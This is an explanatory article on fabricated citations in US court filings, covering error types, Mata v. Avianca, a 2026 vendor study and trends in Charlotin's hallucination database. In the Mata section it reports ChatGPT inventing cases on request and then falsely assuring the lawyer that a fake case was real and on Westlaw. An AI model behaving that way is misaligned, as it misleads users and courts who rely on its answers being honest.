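# AI hallucinations in US court filings and the 2026 study that counted them

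## What is an AI hallucination in a court filing?

An AI hallucination in a court filing is false content that generative AI produced and someone presented to a judge as fact. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes new text in response to a request. It uses a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can write likely text without looking anything up, so an answer about the law can read like careful legal work and still be wrong. The Florida Supreme Court, explaining a change to its rules, described such output as content that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate". In court filings, the false content is mostly about legal sources, especially earlier court decisions.

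A filing is any document that a party submits to a court, such as the complaint that opens a lawsuit or a brief that argues one side of it. Lawyers write many filings, but some people conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer, and US courts call them self-represented or pro se litigants. A court that finds misconduct can impose a sanction, which is a penalty such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's legal fees.

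### What a citation promises

US law comes partly from statutes and partly from past judgments. A court must generally follow what the courts above it have decided on the same point, and may give weight to decisions from other courts. A lawyer who wants a judge to accept a legal argument therefore looks for an earlier decision that accepted it and cites that decision. Verma (2026) writes in *Is this Citation on Point?* that anyone who cites an authority is also representing that it supports the claim.

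The usual form is compact. Here is the citation for the best-known ruling on AI hallucinations, with the page that later courts like to quote:

*Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

| Part | In this citation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Mata v. Avianca* | Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca |
| Volume | 678 | The volume of the series |
| Reporter | F. Supp. 3d | The *Federal Supplement*, third series, which publishes decisions of federal trial courts |
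| First page | 443 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 461 | The page where the reader will find the support |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |
| Year | 2023 | When the court decided |

On page 461, the judge wrote that relying on fake opinions is "an abuse of the adversary system". A federal appeals court repeated the phrase in *Park v. Kim* (2024), as did a California appeals court in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025).

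The volume, reporter and first page are normally enough to find a decision. The case name serves as a check, because it should match the decision found there. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, and lawyers often cite those by a number from a commercial database, such as "2019 WL 1396975", where WL stands for Westlaw.

### Five ways for a citation to be false

*Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University paper by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), sorts the errors found in court records into five types. One citation can contain several of them.

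The clearest kind of hallucination is a citation to a case that does not exist, which is what most people mean by a fabricated citation. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 case in Nevada, a self-represented plaintiff cited the non-existent "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)".

A mismatched case name is a little less obvious, because the citation number is real. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025) cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a Pennsylvania state decision of March 27, 2019, and gave the Westlaw number above. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided on March 28, 2019.

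With a wrong pincite, the cited case is correct but the cited page does not contain the support. Liu and colleagues illustrate this type with *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), which does not quite fit because the lawyer had given no pincite at all. The Ohio court warned that it would disregard citations without one. Their test material has a clearer example, in which they changed a real brief's reference to page 514 of a decision to page 511. A reader would have to open the decision at that page to notice the error.

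In a misquotation, the quoted words do not appear in the cited decision. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2025) attributed to the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" that is not in the decision. Verma describes a similar filing, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but then attributed to it a statement that a lawyer's duty to supervise is "nondelegable". The *Zubulake* rulings discuss a similar idea, but the sentence was made up. A misquotation can be roughly right about the law, which makes it easy to miss.

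Another kind of hallucination is the misrepresented case, a real decision cited for something that isn't in it. A defence lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025) wrote that the Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had required people suing for defamation to show the precise content and origin of the statements. The citation leads to the real decision, but Liu and colleagues found nothing in it about identifying who spoke the words.

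How hard an error is to catch depends on what the checker needs to consult. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a companion article by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, explains that a database lookup can expose non-existent citations and mismatched names. To catch a wrong pincite, a misquotation or a misrepresented case, someone has to read the decision, and checking the pincite requires a copy that shows the official page breaks. A failed lookup is not conclusive proof of fabrication, since free databases are incomplete and some opinions are available only by subscription.

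None of these errors is unique to AI. Liu and colleagues ran their checking software on appellate briefs from before 2022 and found more than ten human errors, including a citation to volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276. They also point to a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009. So a false citation does not by itself show that anyone used a chatbot. Unless the person responsible admits using one, a judge often has to infer it.

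### The duties that already applied

The main rule in federal civil cases is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a document to the court, whether a lawyer or a party without one, certifies "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after further investigation, according to the text reproduced on the website Counsel Stack. If they have not checked the filing, the court may sanction them after giving them notice and a chance to respond, and it must normally hold a lawyer's firm responsible too.

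Lawyers must also follow professional rules. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which take effect in a state when that state adopts them. Two of these rules are relevant to AI hallucinations in court filings.

- Rule 1.1 requires competence. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2016) has the standard wording: the "knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the work.
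- Rule 3.3 requires candour towards the court. Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or knowingly leave an earlier one uncorrected if it matters to the case.

Rule 3.3 applies only when a lawyer acts "knowingly". A lawyer who files an invented case believing it is real has probably not broken that rule, though failing to check the case may well violate Rule 1.1. Once the lawyer learns the truth, Rule 3.3 requires a correction. The professional rules do not apply to self-represented litigants, but Rule 11 does.

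These duties apply to every filing and to the person who presents it, whether a false citation came from ChatGPT, a junior colleague or a typing error. Some courts have added more specific wording. Florida's amended rule makes the signer represent that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", however the signer found them. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, May 2026) asked the federal rules committee to consider something similar for Rule 11, partly to head off separate orders from individual judges who see a gap in it. The federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit has gone further with a rule specific to AI, which requires human review of every filing that uses it, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, November 2026).

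### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca made the problem famous. Mata sued in February 2022 and said that a metal serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and, in January 2023, asked the judge to dismiss it because Mata had sued too late. The Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel, sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

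His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and family members, and he assumed that it was "like a super search engine". In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel used the chat history to reconstruct the exchange. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit. It produced general statements about the law but no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT, in Castel's words, "complied by making them up".

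The results went to the court on March 1. Schwartz was not admitted to practise there, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cited cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions, and named seven. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew anything. Schwartz later testified that he "just never thought it could be made up" and that he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get.

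Castel also searched for the cases and couldn't find them, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation. This was untrue; Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, with purported copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions. ChatGPT had made up six of those eight.

The longest discussion in Castel's ruling is about "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit. It carried the names of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different appeals court. It began as a claim over a man's death and became a claim by a passenger who had lost his seat to overbooking. Its page number fell inside an unrelated case, its docket number belonged to a different case, and several of the decisions it cited did not exist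 either. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cited itself as precedent.

Castel then ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and on May 25 the lawyers first admitted that the cases were bogus. Schwartz attached screenshots showing that he had asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. The program's reply was that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

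On June 22, 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. The fine was modest because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter a repeat of the conduct. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, and Castel believed the lawyers were remorseful. Courts have since imposed heavier penalties.

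Much of the ruling is about what the lawyers did after the warning. Castel wrote that if they had confessed promptly, "the record now would look quite different". Their later conduct mattered legally for two reasons. Rule 11 covers "later advocating" a filing as well as submitting it, so standing by the fake cases in April was a further breach. And because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, precedent in his circuit allowed him to impose them only if he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, not just that their research was sloppy. It counted against Schwartz that he had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet, and that he later told the court ChatGPT had merely supplemented his research when it had supplied nearly all of it.

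Castel held, though, that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith on March 1 by signing the original filing without any inquiry. LoDuca had never used ChatGPT for the case and had trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years, but the court still sanctioned him. In the same ruling, Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

### From a false citation to a recorded case

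*Mata* also shows why counts of hallucinations are easy to misread. The errors entered the court file on March 1, 2023, the other side noticed them by March 15, and the decision that made them public record came on June 22. Most errors need not go through all three steps. If nobody checks a citation, or a lawyer withdraws it before the judge writes about it, there may be no decision to find.

Trackers collect court decisions. The best-known list is *AI Hallucination Cases*, which the researcher Damien Charlotin has kept since April 2025. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some where AI use remained unconfirmed, but he leaves out mere allegations. Each entry is one case, which can include several filings and false citations. *Mata* is one entry, although the lawyers put false material into two filings. Under it Charlotin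 lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The lawyers had admitted to six invented decisions, and Avianca's lawyers had failed to find seven, so even in a dispute this well documented, the number of errors depends on who is counting and what they include.

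## What did the study reported in July 2026 find?

"AI Legal Error Hotspots", an analysis by the company Laine AI, found that cases of AI hallucinations in US courts rose tenfold during 2025, from 25 in the first quarter to 249 in the last. The number fell slightly in the first quarter of 2026. News outlets reported on the analysis around the start of July 2026 and described AI hallucinations in their headlines as "exploding" in US courts. The figures here come from that coverage, including thenote.app's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, a short summary of one report.

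Laine itself sells legal AI. Its entry in Stanford CodeX's directory of legal technology companies, *Laine*, lists a 2024 founding date, headquarters in Geneva, and services covering document drafting, review, negotiation and e-signatures. The directory Legaltech Hub describes the product mainly as a tool for drafting contracts, with independent lawyers available to review the results. The company therefore benefits if people believe that AI is useful but needs a human check, and the thenote.app summary ends with much the same advice. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and most of them can be compared with other counts.

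| Subject | Laine's finding |
|---|---|
| Cases, first quarter of 2025 | 25 |
| Cases, fourth quarter of 2025 | 249 |
| Cases, first quarter of 2026 | Nearly 249 |
| State with the most cases | California, 97 |
| Five leading states together | About 40% of all cases |
| Florida | 1 case in 2024, 28 in 2025 |
| Penalties in California | Over $256,000, about a third of the US total |
| People responsible | Over 60% self-represented, about 37% lawyers |
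| Kind of error | More than half invented authorities |
| Kind of source | Over 80% case law |

The thenote.app summary uses both "filing mistakes" and "cases" for the same numbers. They are most likely recorded cases, which enter the count only when a court rules. The ruling can come months after the filing, as in *Mata*, so many of the 249 decisions from the end of 2025 probably concern filings from that summer or earlier.

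### Where the cases probably came from

Laine's numbers fit the Charlotin database closely, which makes it the likely source.

Charlotin's list allows a rough check of the 25 cases in early 2025. It includes seven US decisions dated between January 1 and January 24, and at that pace the quarter would have ended with about 26. One of the seven concerned a federal public defender who had quoted from a made-up "United States v. Harris". Another, *Kohls v. Ellison*, concerned a Stanford misinformation expert whose declaration to a Minnesota court cited three nonexistent academic articles.

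Yearly totals give a second check. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) reports totals taken from the database on July 27: 11 US decisions in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. Laine's figures for the first and fourth quarters of 2025 total 274, which would leave 250 for the six months in between.

On April 3, three days after the first quarter of 2026 ended, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Charlotin had counted about 800 US cases. Subtracting the 572 decisions from 2023 to 2025 in Langham's totals leaves about 228 for the quarter, close to Laine's "nearly 249". Because 800 is a round number, this estimate could be off by a few dozen.

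The split between lawyers and self-represented litigants also matches. Langham's numbers work out to 59% self-represented and 40% lawyers for 2025, and 61% and 38% for 2026 up to late July. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the self-represented share at about 60% in June.

The match doesn't prove that Laine used the database, because another tracker that had found mostly the same decisions would produce similar numbers. But if Laine did use it, its study and the many articles that quote Charlotin are not independent evidence of a rise. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) is more useful as independent evidence because it reports the publisher's own analysis of court opinions and orders, which found a sevenfold increase in 2025 as of October 20.

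### Was the number of cases "exploding"?

The word is fair for 2025. The number of cases rose tenfold over three quarters, growing by an average factor of about 2.15 per quarter. At the same rate, the first quarter of 2026 would have had about 536 cases, but Laine counted fewer than half that many.

| Quarter | Cases | Cases if growth had been steady |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 25 | 25 |
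| Second and third quarters of 2025 together | About 250 | About 170 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 249 | 249 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Nearly 249 | About 536 |

The 250 cases in the middle of 2025 are what remains of Langham's yearly total after subtracting Laine's two quarters. Steady growth would have produced only about 170. So much of the rise probably came early, and growth may already have been slowing before the end of the year. (Langham's total may include some 2025 decisions that came to light after Laine's count, which would make the real difference smaller.)

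According to thenote.app, "this pace has continued into 2026". The number of cases per quarter did stay very high, but it did not keep growing at the earlier rate. Comparing whole years can obscure this difference, because four quarters with 249 cases each would add up to 996, nearly twice the total for 2025, even if the quarterly number had not increased since the autumn.

The number may not have levelled off. Thenote.app compares the first quarter of 2026 with the "entire" final quarter of 2025, which might mean that Laine had data for only part of the 2026 quarter. If the data ended in February, for example, nearly 249 cases in two months would be a rate of about 375 a quarter, and the number would still have been growing fast. This is less likely given the radio report, whose count ran to the end of March and allows for only about 228 cases in the quarter.

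A more serious problem is that decisions take time to find, so a fresh count is likely to be too low for the latest quarter. Charlotin told WYSU in April that the rate was still increasing, and mentioned a recent day with "10 cases from 10 different courts". One busy day doesn't establish a trend, and his list covers the whole world, but he also sees new decisions before anyone who downloads the list. By July 27, Langham had found 668 US decisions for 2026, while a steady 249 per quarter would have produced about 570. Either Laine's figure for the first quarter was too low or the number rose again in the spring. Even so, 668 is far below what continued doubling would have produced.

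The figure for early 2025 may be too low as well. Charlotin began the list in April 2025 and had to find the first quarter's decisions after the fact. By the fourth quarter the list was well known, and its readers could send in new examples. Judges had also heard more about the problem and may have been quicker to look for it. Better detection could therefore explain some of the tenfold rise, though probably not most of it.

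### The state ranking

California had the most cases, followed by New York, Texas, Florida and Illinois. This ranking mostly reflects population. The five states are among the six most populous (the other is Pennsylvania). They have about 37% of the country's people, based on 2024 estimates, and Laine found that they had about 40% of its cases.

California had 97 cases and 39.4 million residents, or about 2.5 cases per million people. The whole country had about 800 cases in early April and 340 million people, or about 2.4 per million. By this measure, California is about average rather than a "hotspot".

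The comparison assumes that the 97 cases cover the whole period up to March 2026. If they were all from 2025, the right national figure would be 524 cases, or 1.5 per million, and California would be well above average. The longer period seems more likely because thenote.app gives the five states' 40% as a share of all incidents, but the coverage doesn't confirm it.

Population is only a rough basis for comparing states. The number of lawsuits a state's courts handle, and how many of the people in them have no lawyer, matter more. Some cases are also hard to assign to a state. Of 1,058 US cases at the start of June, UNC Law Library put about 720 in federal courts and 340 in state courts. A federal trial court sits in one state, so its cases are easy to assign, but a federal appeals court usually covers several. Charlotin also lists *Thomas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, in which the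 US Tax Court, which covers the whole country, struck out a memorandum that a paralegal had prepared and the lawyer had not reviewed. Anyone who ranks states has to assign such a case to one of them or leave it out.

Florida's rise from 1 case to 28 looks dramatic mainly because the starting number is so low. The single case may be *Gutierrez*, the only Florida decision that Charlotin lists for the last four months of 2024. In that case, a self-represented man filed appendices full of non-existent Florida cases in two appeals about an estate, and did not respond when the court told him to explain. The court dismissed both appeals and barred him from filing anything more in the related estate cases without a lawyer's signature.

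Nationally, Langham's totals rose about fourteenfold between the same two years, from 37 to 524. Florida's "sharp rise" would also have been fourteenfold if the state had had two cases in 2024 instead of one.

### The penalties

If California's $256,000 is about a third of all the penalties, the US total is roughly $770,000. Totals like these depend heavily on a few large penalties. Langham found that fewer than one in five of the 2025 cases led to a monetary penalty, most often between $1,000 and $5,000. Four penalties were above $50,000, so together they exceed $200,000, which is over a quarter of Laine's implied total if Laine counted all four.

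Three known awards show how this could work in California:

- A federal court in Los Angeles awarded more than $66,000 in legal fees to clients of the law firm Arnold & Porter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Their opponent had kept filing fake citations even after apologising for earlier ones.
- In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the same federal district court awarded $31,100 to the defence over briefs with nine incorrect citations, as NDNY-FCBA's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* records.
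- A state appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were made up, according to LAist's *LA attorney issued historic fine over ChatGPT fabrications*.

Together these come to about $107,000, or 42% of California's total if Laine included all three. Arnold & Porter had asked for more than $210,000. If the judge had granted the full request, the state's total would have been more than 50% higher for the same number of hallucinations.

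Judges also use large awards to punish other misconduct. In the Arnold & Porter case, the judge objected to duplicative motions and "bad faith" litigation as well as the fake citations. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that in many sanctions decisions "the hallucination bit is only one factor amongst many". An award of legal fees also repays the other side for its work, so the same misconduct can cost more when the opponent's lawyers are expensive. California's third of the money is therefore weak evidence that its judges are stricter or that its litigants behave worse.

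Laine also compared states by the percentage of cases that ended in severe penalties, but for small states this percentage is not meaningful without the number of cases next to it. The comparison included Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000 people and, at the national rate of 2.4 cases per million, would have one or two cases in total. With two cases, the percentage can only be 0, 50 or 100.

### The errors and the tools

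More than half of the errors that Laine classified were authorities that do not exist, perhaps partly because these are easy to notice. UNC Law Library contrasts plain fake cases and quotations with "trickier" inaccuracies, such as misstatements of what a real case decided. Invented authorities could therefore make up a considerably smaller share of all the errors people file than of the errors courts write about.

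Over 80% of the counted errors concerned case law, and the rest concerned statutes, regulations and other material. Legal arguments may cite cases more often than statutes, so this doesn't mean that language models are more reliable about statutes.

Laine found that most of the filings did not name an AI tool, and that ChatGPT was named most often in those that did. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford that studies law and technology, examined 114 US cases from the Charlotin database that involved lawyers. Most of these also named no tool, and ChatGPT accounted for half of those that did. ChatGPT could come first just because it has the most users. Comparing the tools' error rates would require knowing how many people used each one for legal work and filed the results without trouble.

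## Is the number of recorded cases still rising?

Damien Charlotin's list of court decisions is still growing, but the number of decisions per quarter seems to have peaked in early 2026. The published figures show a steep fall since then. Some of the fall is probably real, and some comes from the delay in adding decisions to the list.

### How Charlotin compiles the list

Charlotin teaches legal data analysis at the French universities HEC Paris and Sciences Po. He had already built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations for his doctoral thesis at Cambridge. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, he began the hallucination list after noticing how little data there was, and he wanted to know whether hallucinations "were actually an issue".

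He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches, and software that extracts and tags the details. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get, but it still has gaps. *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted that many state trial court decisions never reach a searchable database.

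Charlotin includes a decision only if it discusses AI use in more than a passing reference. The court doesn't have to punish anyone, and it can merely imply that the material was hallucinated. He describes his inclusion of some unconfirmed cases as "a judgment call on my part". One entry is for a decision in which a bankruptcy judge in Georgia could not find a case that a debtor had cited and remarked that it might be an AI "hallucination".

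Such inferences are common. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026, and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Of these, 321 listed the AI tool only as "Implied", a label Charlotin seems to use mostly where the court inferred that AI was involved. Another 145 listed it as "Unidentified".

Like Laine, Charlotin could gain from public worry about hallucinations, because he sells PelAIkan, an automated citation checker he developed from the database. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) describes a free tier of three documents a month, with paid plans above that. But anyone can download the full list and recount it, as Vaquill did, and Charlotin's own view of the problem is less alarming than most of the coverage that quotes him.

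### Citations of unknown origin

*State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, is hard for any tracker to classify because the court did not determine where two fictitious citations in a brief had come from. The lawyer acknowledged that the cited cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she could not explain how they got into the brief. She told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

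Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that her denial doesn't prove AI wasn't used. It also reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed *Smith* as a generative AI incident, although Axis's published rules exclude judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from. Charlotin's exception for unconfirmed AI use would allow him to include it, so the same decision can properly belong on one list and not on another.

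The Nebraska Supreme Court had faced a similar denial earlier in the year in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal. It struck out a brief full of nonexistent or inaccurate citations, which the other side attributed to generative AI. The lawyer denied using it, even though 57 of the 63 citations contained errors, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026).

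A denial can also be sincere but mistaken. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon case on the list, a lawyer cited two invented cases. He said he had used Microsoft's Copilot to fix grammar and awkward sentences, not to do legal research. Someone who thinks of such a program as an editing aid might honestly say that AI wrote nothing.

Cases of unknown origin make any count uncertain. They would distort the trend only if their share changed over time, or if a tracker became stricter or more lenient about counting them.

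### From 87 cases to 2,334

The list had 87 cases on May 18, 2025. A week later it had 116, according to a blog post by Willison (2025), a software developer. By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334. The table below adds totals from other dates, including one from NexLaw (2026), a legal AI vendor.

| Date | Worldwide | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 18, 2025 | 87 | | The Volokh Conspiracy |
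| May 25, 2025 | 116 | | Willison |
| July 3, 2025 | 168 | | Willison |
| December 2025 | About 660 | | NexLaw |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | | Charlotin |
| Start of June 2026 | 1,545 | 1,058 | TinyApps; UNC Law Library |
| July 27, 2026 | | 1,240 | Langham |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 | Vaquill |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | | Robert |

In early summer 2025, the list grew by a little more than one case a day. From mid-May to October 10, 2026, it grew by almost exactly five a day, and after that by about three and a half. US additions were also steady, at a little over three a day from June to October 2026.

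These numbers depend on when Charlotin added cases to his list as well as when courts decided them. In that one week of May 2025 he added 29 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy had counted only a little over 22 decisions from the whole previous month, so he was evidently still catching up on older ones. Langham, for example, confuses the two dates in writing that Charlotin began tracking on April 14, 2023. That is the date of an early entry, a Brazilian ruling about a brief co-written with ChatGPT, and he started the list two years later.

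NexLaw made a more consequential mistake when it cited the rise from about 660 cases in December 2025 to 1,174 in early 2026 as proof of "acceleration, not plateau". By November 2026, the list contained about 944 decisions from before 2026. Roughly 280 of them were missing from the December count because courts had not yet issued them or Charlotin had not yet found them. These decisions could account for more than half of the increase NexLaw cited.

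### The quarterly figures for 2026

Determining whether courts are issuing more of these decisions requires sorting them by decision date. Robert reports the following figures for 2026, as of November 23.

| Quarter of 2026 | Decisions | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, up to November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

Robert calls these court filings, but Charlotin counts decisions. *Texas Lawyer*, a Law.com publication that Robert cites, had reported the decline on November 16.

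Robert doesn't say so, but the figures must be worldwide, because they add up to 1,390, which is too many for the US alone. The US total on October 10 was 1,492. Going by Langham's yearly totals, at least 572 of those decisions were from 2023 to 2025, which leaves at most 920 for 2026. Even if every case that Charlotin added between October 10 and November 23 had been American, the US total for 2026 would have been at most 1,070.

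Nobody seems to have published the same quarterly breakdown for the United States alone, but US cases made up 68% of the list in October. Applying that share to each quarter gives a rough estimate of 315 US decisions in the first, 295 in the second and 255 in the third. The first figure is well above Laine's "nearly 249", which probably came from a less complete version of the list. By this estimate, the US count was still rising at the turn of the year, after Laine's figures had seemed to level off.

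The yearly total still rose. The list had about 920 US decisions from 2026, about three quarters more than the 524 from all of 2025, with almost three months of the year still to go. Worldwide, it had more decisions from 2026 than from all earlier years combined. So 2026 was by far the worst year so far, even though the numbers fell during it.

### How much of the decline is real?

The most recent figures are probably too low, like those for the last quarter in Laine's data, but Charlotin's earlier totals can be used to estimate how many decisions are missing.

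By November 2026 the list had about 1,406 decisions from before April, plus 435 from the second quarter. If those 435 were spread evenly over the quarter, courts had issued about 1,630 of the listed decisions by May 17. The list had only 1,455 that day, so it was missing about 175 decisions that were added later. The same calculation for June 4 gives about 170 missing decisions.

If the list was also missing 170 decisions on November 23, all from July or later, the rate since July 1 would be about 4.5 a day, compared with 5.1 in the first quarter and 4.8 in the second. The apparent collapse in the autumn would disappear, leaving a decline of about 12% from the first quarter.

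The true decline could be larger, because some of the missing decisions will date from before July and Charlotin may now be finding new ones faster than he did in the spring. It could also be smaller if state court decisions take especially long to reach him. But growth would match that of 2025 only if the list were missing several hundred decisions, many more than it was missing in May.

The delay between filing and decision also matters, and it can be longer than in *Mata* when a judge settles the main dispute first. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, the defendants reported fabricated quotations in January 2026. The court ruled on the underlying dispute in February and kept the AI problem open for months afterwards. Many decisions from the third quarter therefore concern documents filed in the spring or earlier. If people began filing fewer false citations in the summer of 2026, most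 of the effect would not be visible yet.

### Other counts

Lexis and Westlaw, two commercial research services, now attach a warning to decisions that discuss suspect citations. UNC Law Library counted these warnings on June 5, 2026, which provides an independent check on the size of Charlotin's list.

| Early June 2026 | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
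| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three lists have fairly similar counts for federal courts, where Westlaw has about 90% as many cases as Charlotin. For state courts, Westlaw has fewer than half as many. This fits The Volokh Conspiracy's point that some decisions never become searchable, and it suggests that all three lists miss more state cases than federal ones. Most US litigation takes place in state courts, so federal courts probably account for a smaller share of the problem than of the recorded cases.

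*Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, from the University of Illinois Chicago's law library, reports 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figure is about 2.4 times the quarterly average for 2025, but this comparison exaggerates the speed of growth because the 2025 cases were concentrated late in the year.

UIC's numbers match Charlotin's well. About 68% of his US cases were federal in June, which implies roughly 357 federal cases in 2025. If the 220 federal cases in early 2026 were 68% of the US total, that total was about 320, almost the same as the estimate from the worldwide figures. Either both lists are nearly complete for federal courts or they share some of their sources.

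Liu and colleagues at Princeton found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and concluded that the number was "growing year-over-year". Their findings are weaker evidence about the trend than they seem. The researchers merged their own cases with Charlotin's data, so the two counts overlap. Their graph also shows the cumulative number of filings, which rises with every new case, so a slowdown would appear only as a gentler slope.

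None of these counts extends to the summer or autumn of 2026. For now, the evidence of a decline comes from Charlotin's list alone.

### Charlotin's explanation

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, AI must have improved fast enough to outweigh its growing use. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while recorded cases fall, a given use of AI would be less likely than before to end in a judge's decision.

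The number of recorded cases could stop rising without any change in the models. Lawyers may check their citations more often, out of fear of sanctions or because checking software has become easier to get. Opponents may point out errors early enough for the other side to withdraw them, which often leaves no decision to record. Judges may also have become so used to false citations that they ignore some. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, from the summer of 2026, called them "almost routine". Charlotin's count doesn't show which of these explanations apply. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT models up to those of late 2025 and did not find a steady improvement.

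Others did not expect a decline. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that the problem "shows no sign of abating", and cited Charlotin's count of 239 US cases involving lawyers. UIC Law Library predicted in the summer that AI errors would increase before they decreased, as more lawyers, experts and litigants used the technology. The court's statement was reasonable at the time, near what now looks like the peak. UIC's prediction was about errors rather than recorded cases, so it could still be right if a smaller share of errors lead to court decisions.

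Charlotin also thinks the problem is smaller than the publicity suggests. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he said. His view is more credible because it does not help him sell a citation checker. A UNC Law Library writer who read many of the decisions thought instead that the problem was widespread and that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". They could both be right if there are few recorded cases but many unrecorded ones. Charlotin acknowledges in his description of the database that the universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider" than his list.

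### Subtler errors

Recorded cases might also be falling because the errors have become harder to notice, a possibility *Texas Lawyer* raised in its report on the decline. A language model that no longer invents cases can still misquote a real one or get its holding wrong. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a misrepresented case passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation-checking service, and that a quick skim may only confirm that the case concerns a related area of law.

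*Leiske v. Kidd* shows how hard AI errors can be for a reader to notice. Brinsa writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the day after the defendants reported fabricated quotations in a brief, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise it and had not verified the citations. The cases he had cited were real. He then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the invented words but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the decisions. The defendants objected that he was treating the errors as typos.

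The edit made the brief harder to check. With the quotation marks in place, a reader could search the decisions for the exact words and find them missing. Once the marks were removed, a reader could discover the problem only by reading the decisions and comparing them with what the brief claimed.

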